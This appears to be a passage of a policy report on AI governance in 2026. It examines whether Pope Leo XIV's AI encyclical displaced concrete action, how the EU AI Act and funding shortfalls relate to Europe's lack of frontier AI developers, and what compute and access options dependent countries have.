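Arruñada's complaint is about one document. The general claim that warnings take the place of building can mean three different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

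Issuing warnings may take time that people could have spent writing laws or testing models. Adibuah (2026) reports in *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* that the encyclical inspired a three-day meeting in July of more than 200 academics, innovators and Nobel laureates, who were to draft a declaration. That is about 600 person-days, or less than three years of one person's work. This time was lost only if the participants would otherwise have done something more useful. Some of the scientists might have helped test a frontier model, but most theologians could not have.

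Another criticism is that warnings let people feel they have acted without doing much. A politician who praises the encyclical may feel, or persuade voters, that they have dealt with AI. Companies can benefit too. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke at the launch, and in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the Pope thanked him and accepted his invitation to "walk together". Anthropic could gain goodwill from this without giving anyone else more control over Claude.

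Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the tendency of people who have done something good to feel entitled to do less afterwards. Experiments have found a modest average effect, which shrinks when researchers correct for unpublished negative results. The effect concerns individuals, and a parliament may behave differently.

The last possibility is that warnings leave the decisions to the people who build AI. While critics discuss principles, engineers choose the training data and executives set the release date. Leo describes something similar, writing that some people compete over new technologies, others reflect on them, and most watch and hope for the best. This is the most convincing of the three claims because it assumes nothing about psychology, only that critics lack the staff, access or legal power to affect the choice. But the executives would still have made the decisions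 if the Pope had said nothing, so his warning replaced action only if it left them freer than his silence would have.

### Critics who want opposite remedies

Other critics also find something missing from the encyclical, but they disagree about what. *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that Leo largely overlooks policies to spread AI's benefits. It compares this to a food policy that focuses on preventing contamination and pays little attention to feeding the hungry. It adds that technology firms obey laws and compete with one another, and that concentration alone doesn't prove harm.

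That last point is correct, but Leo worries that concentrated power tends to escape public oversight, which can happen without bad intent. ITIF also compares AI to a hammer, which can build a home or serve as a weapon. The comparison doesn't suit software that ranks job applicants, because its designers choose what it measures and ignores before any employer uses it.

Magatte, a Senegalese entrepreneur, also wants more people to use AI, but her main concern is who would write the rules. Powerful countries and large companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists, while a founder in Dakar may have no representative when the rules are written. She argues that Leo's sentence about a few people determining morality applies equally when those few are regulators and diplomats. She cites World Bank figures showing that 2.2 billion people remain offline and that low-income countries account for less than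 1% of ChatGPT use. A system of official permission could be one more obstacle for these people.

Magatte would ban autonomous lethal weapons and mass tracking, hold companies liable for serious harm, and give people an explanation and an appeal when an automated system refuses them work or credit. Otherwise, people could build without permission. Leo also asks for explanations and appeals. In August, Leo XIV (2026) told Catholic legislators in *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* that oversight could be local and national as well as international, and warned that poorer countries could become dependent on richer ones. Magatte's criticism is therefore mostly about what governments might do with his advice, though he leaves them wide discretion. Her preference for remedies after the event works well for a refused loan but would work badly for an open-weight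 model that helped someone make a biological weapon, since nobody could recall the copies.

Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that Leo asked for too little. It compares parts of the encyclical to a 2022 AI ethics paper concerned with biased algorithms and water use. Leo doesn't discuss artificial general intelligence or the catastrophic risks that many scientists fear, although the Vatican had discussed both in January 2025. He recommends retraining for people who lose their jobs, which would help little if AI could do most jobs. A reader of the article suggested that the head of an AI company would much rather hear a lecture on water than a demand for independent tests before every release. This comparison is a useful way to judge a moral warning, because a company can easily welcome a demand that places no burden on it.

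Transformer misses one passage that bears on the danger of concentrated power. Leo warns that rulers could one day deny rights that now seem secure, after winning the apparent consent of frightened or manipulated people. This resembles Hadshar's scenario in which elections continue but no longer restrain a small elite. Dulle (2026) reports in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* that Leo told journalists in September "we can't just sit back".

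UnHerd, an online magazine, is mostly favourable but finds the encyclical too long, at 40,000 words, and too apologetic. It notes that Pius XI attacked a "despotic economic dictatorship" in 1931 and that Leo XIII was similarly blunt. The encyclical's length and politeness may limit how many people it moves to act, but if few people finish it, it is also unlikely to make many complacent.

### What Leo asked for and what the Vatican built

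In the encyclical, Leo already asks for much of what its critics say a moral warning leaves out. He wants strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who accept their responsibilities. He also warns against declaring rights in a "purely formal sense" while violations continue, and writes that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough.

Lilienthal's consultants designed an institution in 1946. Leo asks for one, which is much easier, but doesn't explain who would appoint AI's overseers or how they would get into a laboratory. He holds that the Church's social teaching supplies principles, not technical solutions, and that the Church shouldn't take over the work of the state. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves somebody else to design the institution.

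The Vatican did create one new body, a commission on AI that Leo approved on 3 May, three weeks before he published the encyclical (Czerny, *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi*, 2026). Its members represent seven Vatican institutions, and they share information and coordinate projects, including policies on the Vatican's own use of AI. At the first meeting, in June, the suggested first steps included listing existing initiatives and writing guidelines for internal use (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*, 2026). These are sensible tasks, but the commission does little to answer the objection because it can't inspect a company or hear the courier's appeal.

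On 30 October, Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican that the principles were already known but that the international institutions to put them into practice were missing. He called finding those institutions the "most urgent" challenge, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). This was partly a reply to his critics and partly a concession, since five months after the encyclical he was still looking for the bodies it called for. It also made Magatte's worry about distant rule-makers more pressing.

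The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, co-sponsored the meeting. Its head, the physicist Max Tegmark, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. Such praise might encourage governments to act.

### What *Rerum Novarum* did for workers

Defenders of moral warnings can argue that warnings help create the public demand that institutions grow out of. Their best example is *Rerum Novarum*, which, according to Transformer, gave the modern labour movement moral backing.

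The workers' associations that Leo XIII endorsed in his 1891 encyclical already existed, and labour reform had already begun. Britain had legalised trade unions by 1871 and France by 1884. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance for workers in 1883. Cardinal Henry Manning helped to settle the London dock strike in 1889, and the historian Paul Misner traces Catholic social movements in Europe back to the early nineteenth century.

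Leo XIII's endorsement made it easier for Catholics to join unions. A worker whose priest distrusted them could now cite the Pope. In 1894 miners in Germany's Ruhr region founded a Christian union, and similar unions spread in Belgium, the Netherlands and elsewhere. In the United States John Ryan, a priest, developed the 1891 encyclical's idea of a fair wage in a 1906 book and later helped to draft Minnesota's minimum-wage law of 1913. His work shows fairly clearly how the encyclical's moral claim led to a law, though this took 22 years and required someone who could draft legislation.

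The results did not always help workers. Leo XIII also wanted to keep them away from socialism, so the Christian unions competed with socialist ones. When other miners in the Ruhr went on strike in 1912, the Christian union did not join them, and the strike failed.

UnHerd suggests that Catholic social thought also helps explain Europe's peace and prosperity after 1945, because it influenced leaders such as Konrad Adenauer and Robert Schuman. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, however, argues that Europe's Catholic parties grew out of the Church's fight with anticlerical governments, and that Church leaders neither planned nor wanted them. If he is right, a threat to Catholic interests did more to organise Catholic voters than any papal teaching did.

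*Rerum Novarum* therefore supports the modest claim that a moral statement can strengthen a movement that already has members, organisers and a grievance. The movement to control AI has some of these, including the employees who signed July's open letter and the public testing institutes, but it has much less time because developers release new models every few months.

### How to tell whether a warning displaced action

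Arruñada offers an argument but no measurements. Each version of the objection would need a different kind of evidence, and nobody has yet published any about the encyclical.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the encyclical's record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings use up effort | A ministry or funder moves staff or money from testing and drafting laws to conferences | The July summit took time, but nobody has shown what it replaced |
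| Warnings give a cheap sense of having acted | People who read or endorse a warning then do less than similar people who didn't | No published comparison |
| Warnings leave decisions to those who build | Officials drop or delay a binding rule because they think the warning is enough | No documented case |

The claim about a cheap sense of having acted would be the easiest to test. Researchers could give half of a large group a passage from the encyclical and the other half a neutral text about AI, then invite everyone to write to a legislator in support of an oversight agency. If 50% of the people with the neutral text wrote and only 45% of the others did, the warning would have displaced action. If 55% wrote, it would have created demand. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group, where *p* is the starting rate and *d* is the difference to detect:

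16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600

This is affordable, but it would measure what individuals do in the following days, while governments take years to set up an agency. To judge the encyclical's effect on governments, researchers would have to estimate what those governments would have done without it. Six months is too short for that, and so many other things affected AI policy in 2026 that the encyclical's effect would be hard to isolate.

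The White House accord of September is a more likely case of substitution than the encyclical, because President Trump, unlike Leo, could have asked Congress for a law instead. The objection is therefore stronger against governments, which can pass laws and fund laboratories.

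## Europe's rules and its lack of frontier developers

The European Union acted early on warnings about AI and passed a broad, binding law in 2024, but none of the leading frontier developers is European. Critics say Europe wrote rules when it should have been building AI. This is the substitution objection applied to law instead of moral warnings. It is easier to test than the complaint against the Pope because the law's dates can be compared with the industry's.

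### What the AI Act lets Brussels demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models as well as particular uses of AI. Anyone who sells such a model in the EU must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train one. At the speed and rate of use that Davidson and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would pass that limit in about two weeks:

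10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 14 days

Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Britain's and America's testing institutes have no such powers.

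The Act mainly applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so a developer can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. It doesn't cover systems built only for military use. Woodward and Rogoyski also think regulators pay too little attention to how developers use models internally, and the Hugging Face break-in began during such use. The Commission can forbid a company to sell a model but can't require it to, so the Act would not have kept Fable 5 running in June.

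An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants. These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment did not delay the duties for frontier models.

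### Did regulation cost Europe its frontier developers?

The AI Act came too late to be the main cause of Europe's lack of frontier developers, but many European founders think regulation is holding them back. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from entrepreneurs and scientists across the EU, puts "Simplification over Suffocation" first among its five priorities.

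| Date | European rules | The AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | No AI law or proposal | Google buys DeepMind, a London laboratory |
| May 2018 | EU data protection law (GDPR) begins to apply | OpenAI is two years old |
| July 2019 | No AI law or proposal | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | Former OpenAI staff are setting up Anthropic |
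| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| May 2025 | The Act's first bans apply, but no duties for frontier models | The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and the EU under 5% |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | The gap is already wide |

Investors can react to a law before it applies, so the 2021 proposal might have discouraged some of them. The GDPR is a more plausible cause because it is older. The economists Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in European technology firms fell relative to American ones after the GDPR took effect. Their study covered a short period and the whole technology sector, so it can't show that Europe lost a frontier laboratory. In the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, experts advising the Commission also named legal uncertainty about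 training data and shortages of growth capital and talent as barriers.

Britain, Canada and Japan also have no frontier developers of their own, although Britain left the EU before the Commission proposed the Act, and Canada and Japan have nothing as strict. DeepMind began in London, but Google bought it four years before the GDPR applied. Alphabet now owns it, and Woodward and Rogoyski count its best models as American products.

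Lack of money explains more of Europe's shortage of frontier developers than its rules do. The Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* reports that EU start-ups attract just 6% of the world's venture funding for AI, and that Europe loses many of its best researchers to American companies with more capital. This is partly circular, because investors put money where the leading companies already are. But Europe also makes it harder for a promising company to grow. A Finnish pension fund that wants to back a Spanish start-up has to deal with Spanish securities and insolvency law, which is one reason the Centre's *AI preparedness* recommends a single framework for EU capital markets.

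Higher energy prices explain little of the fifteenfold gap in computing power between Europe and America. European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $700 million at an assumed American price of $80 each and $1.4 billion at twice that. The data centre costs nearly $40 billion, or $8 billion a year if it lasts five years, so the higher electricity price adds only about 8% to the annual cost. Waiting years for a permit and a grid connection is probably more damaging, because the chips lose value quickly.

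It is harder to tell whether writing rules made European leaders less willing to spend. The Commission announced a €200 billion investment programme in February 2025, nearly four years after it proposed the Act. That order fits the substitution objection, but a simpler explanation is that European leaders didn't expect AI to advance so quickly. Britain had no such law and invested little in frontier models either.

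### The *Europe 2031* scenario

*Europe 2031* (2026), a fictional scenario by Daan Juijn, Michiel Bakker and six others, gives the simpler explanation for Europe's lack of frontier developers, which is that Europe misjudged how fast AI would advance, how much it would change and how easily Europe could catch up. For example, European leaders took a cheap and capable Chinese model as proof that compute hardly mattered. *Europe 2031* does describe one way that rules have directly reduced capacity: data protection rules bar most European civil servants from using frontier systems, so many of the people who regulate AI don't understand it well.

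The scenario came out on 11 June 2026, a day before the American order that took two Claude models offline. In its version of 2027, criminals use a powerful open-weight model to launch a wave of ransomware, and organisations that had switched to weaker European AI are hit hardest. In 2029 the United States runs short of compute and rations frontier AI by country. It puts most of Europe in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve Europe's supply. By 2031 the US government is moving to take over ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines for advanced chips.

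Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, notes that the scenario had placed a restriction like the June order three years after the real one. That made the scenario look prophetic, but the real order lasted 18 days, concerned a security flaw, and left Americans without the models too. It showed that Washington could cut off its allies, but not that it would do so to save compute for itself.

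*Europe 2031* recommends very large investments in energy, chips and data centres, with tens of gigawatts of compute in Europe. Europe would build much of this with American companies, under European jurisdiction and in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. It also recommends a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, labour laws that help people change jobs, investment in robotics, and a hopeful account of what AI could do for society.

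In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner objects that the fictional scenario hides most of its assumptions. She argues that Europe could err by dismissing a real danger or by committing itself to prepare for one that never arrives, and that the scenario covers only the first mistake. This is a fair criticism of using fiction to set a budget. If AI progress slowed, Europe could be left with tens of gigawatts of ageing chips. Faster permits and more expertise in government would be useful whether or not progress slowed.

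### Leaving the race or bargaining for access

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that Europe should stop chasing frontier models and concentrate on using AI well. He compares the strongest models to a Ferrari, which would do nothing for public transport in Paris. Most companies and governments could do their everyday work with older or open-weight models. He also sees a contradiction in the scenario's main recommendation. The more American technology Europe installs, the more it depends on the United States, and American law applies to American companies wherever their data centres are.

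Caudron is right about most office work, which Anthropic's customers could still do without Fable 5. But an organisation attacked by a frontier model can't choose how strong that model is. Caudron also argues that no superpower could use its lead in AI against others without bringing down the world order. That may be true of an all-out attempt at domination, but the June order was a much smaller use of the same power, and the world order survived.

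*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), published in September, takes the opposite view. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the experts behind it, including Margrethe Vestager, a former EU competition commissioner, and the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion. They consider guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial, but would rather secure it from foreign companies than pay for a European frontier project. Nič (2026), in the Czech newsletter article *Evropa a špičková AI*, reports their estimate that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in its first three years. The experts think a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst option.

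Their alternative is "compute for access". A European country would offer an American or Chinese developer land, a grid connection and quick permits. In return, the developer would promise Europeans the same access as its domestic customers, including to restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing. If it broke the promise, it could lose its favourable electricity supply or, in an extreme case, the use of its chips. RAND Europe (2025) had suggested something similar a year earlier, advising the EU to make itself indispensable instead of self-sufficient.

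The strategy also aims to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026). Europe would have to more than triple its current capacity, because the world's total is growing too. If that total grew tenfold by 2030, Europe's capacity would have to grow thirtyfold.

*‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) rejects this kind of bargain, especially the idea that America should supply the models and Europe the factories. Caffarra argues that the side with better alternatives takes most of the gains, and that a factory loses its alternatives once it has built a foreign model into its work. Suppose AI saves a toolmaker €10 million a year. If switching suppliers costs €1 million, its supplier can't raise the price by much more than that. After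 several years of integration, switching might cost €8 million, and the supplier could take most of the savings. Caffarra adds that European businesses went through this with American app stores and search engines, and that contracts rarely hold when circumstances change.

Her argument is strongest for factories, because they would hand over their data and know-how as well as their money. A data centre gives the host country some leverage, because the owner can't move it and the country controls its electricity. But this leverage offers little protection against an order like the one in June. If Washington told a developer to cut off foreigners, the developer would break its contract with Spain rather than face criminal charges at home. Spain could then switch off the data centre, but this would punish a company that had no choice, and perhaps some Spanish customers too. Threatening a shutdown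 would work better against a developer that wanted to save scarce compute for customers at home.

Europe could also threaten to restrict sales by ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. The Centre for Future Generations doubts that Europe could use this threat freely, given the political risks. Cutting off ASML's customers would reduce Europe's own supply of imported chips.

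### What a dependent state can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several kinds of protection, because each leaves gaps. They put access guarantees first, followed by domestic inference, open-weight models, pooled regional capacity and talent.

| Option | Likely cost | European example | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Mostly political and commercial concessions | The EU's July 2026 cybersecurity plan | Sudden withdrawal of a foreign model |
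| Domestic inference | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Britain's Isambard-AI, about 5 megawatts | Loss of a foreign service; foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight fallback | Single-digit millions to adapt a model, plus the machines to run it | A British open-weight model planned for late 2026 | Withdrawal of closed models; neglect of local languages |
| Pooled regional capacity | Billions | Seven planned EU "gigafactories" | Costs too high for one country |
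| Evaluation and talent | Tens of millions a year | Britain's AI Security Institute | Being unable to judge or operate a model |

An access guarantee would need published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. Europe has none of these yet. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* describes nine measures that the Commission announced in July. They came with no new legislation, and Bertuzzi (2026) calls them mostly recommendations in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU waited three months. The United Arab Emirates got firmer terms from Washington, but had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

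Domestic inference is more affordable. Running Kimi K3 takes at least 24 chips, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more, and 64 would cost about $3.2 million. A government could run many such installations for the price of a few fighter jets. Britain has committed £2 billion to increasing its public compute twentyfold by 2030, but a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as the British supercomputer Isambard-AI.

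A government that relies on open-weight models should keep its own copy of the weights, because a download site can close as easily as a paid service. In July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case to officials. China could also stop its companies from releasing new versions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise important organisations to have two suppliers, preferably one in each producer state, plus an open-weight model at home, and to practise switching between them.

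Europe hopes to afford larger machines by pooling resources. The EU originally planned four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission now wants seven, operating by mid-2028. At the original size, the seven would hold about 700,000 chips in total, compared with some 550,000 already in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

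On 2 December 2026 seven countries also launched the European Future AI Initiative, a nonprofit research laboratory. The founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) gives the figure), and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, says it will have 100 million chip-hours a year. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running without a break:

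100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The new laboratory's €1 billion would pay for less than a day and a half of spending on the €800 billion catch-up project. The laboratory makes more sense as a place to try new kinds of AI, as its founders intend, than as a rival to OpenAI.

Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, reports that 19 EU countries also plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one European frontier model. Spreading money over many projects may suit industrial AI, where a carmaker and a hospital need different things, but it is a poor way to pay for frontier training.

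All of these options need skilled people. Europe may have an opportunity here, because the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Woodward and Rogoyski think a state with little money would almost certainly gain more protection today from fixing weak passwords and unpatched software than from training a model.

### What rules can achieve without capacity

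A regulator can influence a developer that wants access to its market, even if the regulator's country has no frontier laboratory. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used data protection law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, a market of nearly 60 million people. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer information about how it used data, and a form that let Europeans object to having their data used in training.

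Meta responded differently. In July 2024, it announced that it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU, and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. That September, the licence for the new models excluded companies based in the EU. Meta gave Llama away, so it lost little revenue by withholding it, while OpenAI had paying customers in Italy.

A shortage of compute makes it easier for developers to leave Europe. Suppose a developer earns €1 billion a year in Europe and a new rule would cost it €100 million. It would normally comply. But if it could use the same chips to earn €950 million from customers elsewhere, leaving would cost it only €50 million, which is less than the cost of complying. Nič reports that the September strategy raises the same concern, that developers short of compute may not need European customers. More computing power in Europe would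 therefore make its rules more effective, if European customers could count on using it.

The Commission also needs its own technical capacity to use the AI Act well. If it ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, it would have to explain what was wrong with the model, and the company's lawyers would challenge any weak test. Engineers who can test models rigorously would cost tens of millions of euros a year, far less than €800 billion. Europe can afford this testing capacity even if it never trains a frontier model.

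### The choice for poorer countries

Most poorer countries have neither Europe's market nor a company like ASML, so a developer could leave them without losing much. These countries also face the same attackers as Europe. In 2022 ransomware attacks led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, and AI could make such attacks cheaper.

Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier training is out of reach for these countries and that attempting it would take money from better uses. Kenya is instead using its geothermal energy to attract a data centre campus with foreign partners, though the hardware and platforms will also be foreign. India supports models trained on its own languages for health and education, and the Emirates are financing a supercomputer there that uses American chips. A smaller country could share machines with its neighbours and adapt an open-weight model for a few million dollars.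 That would keep useful services running if a foreign company withdrew, but give the country hardly any say over what the strongest models are allowed to do.
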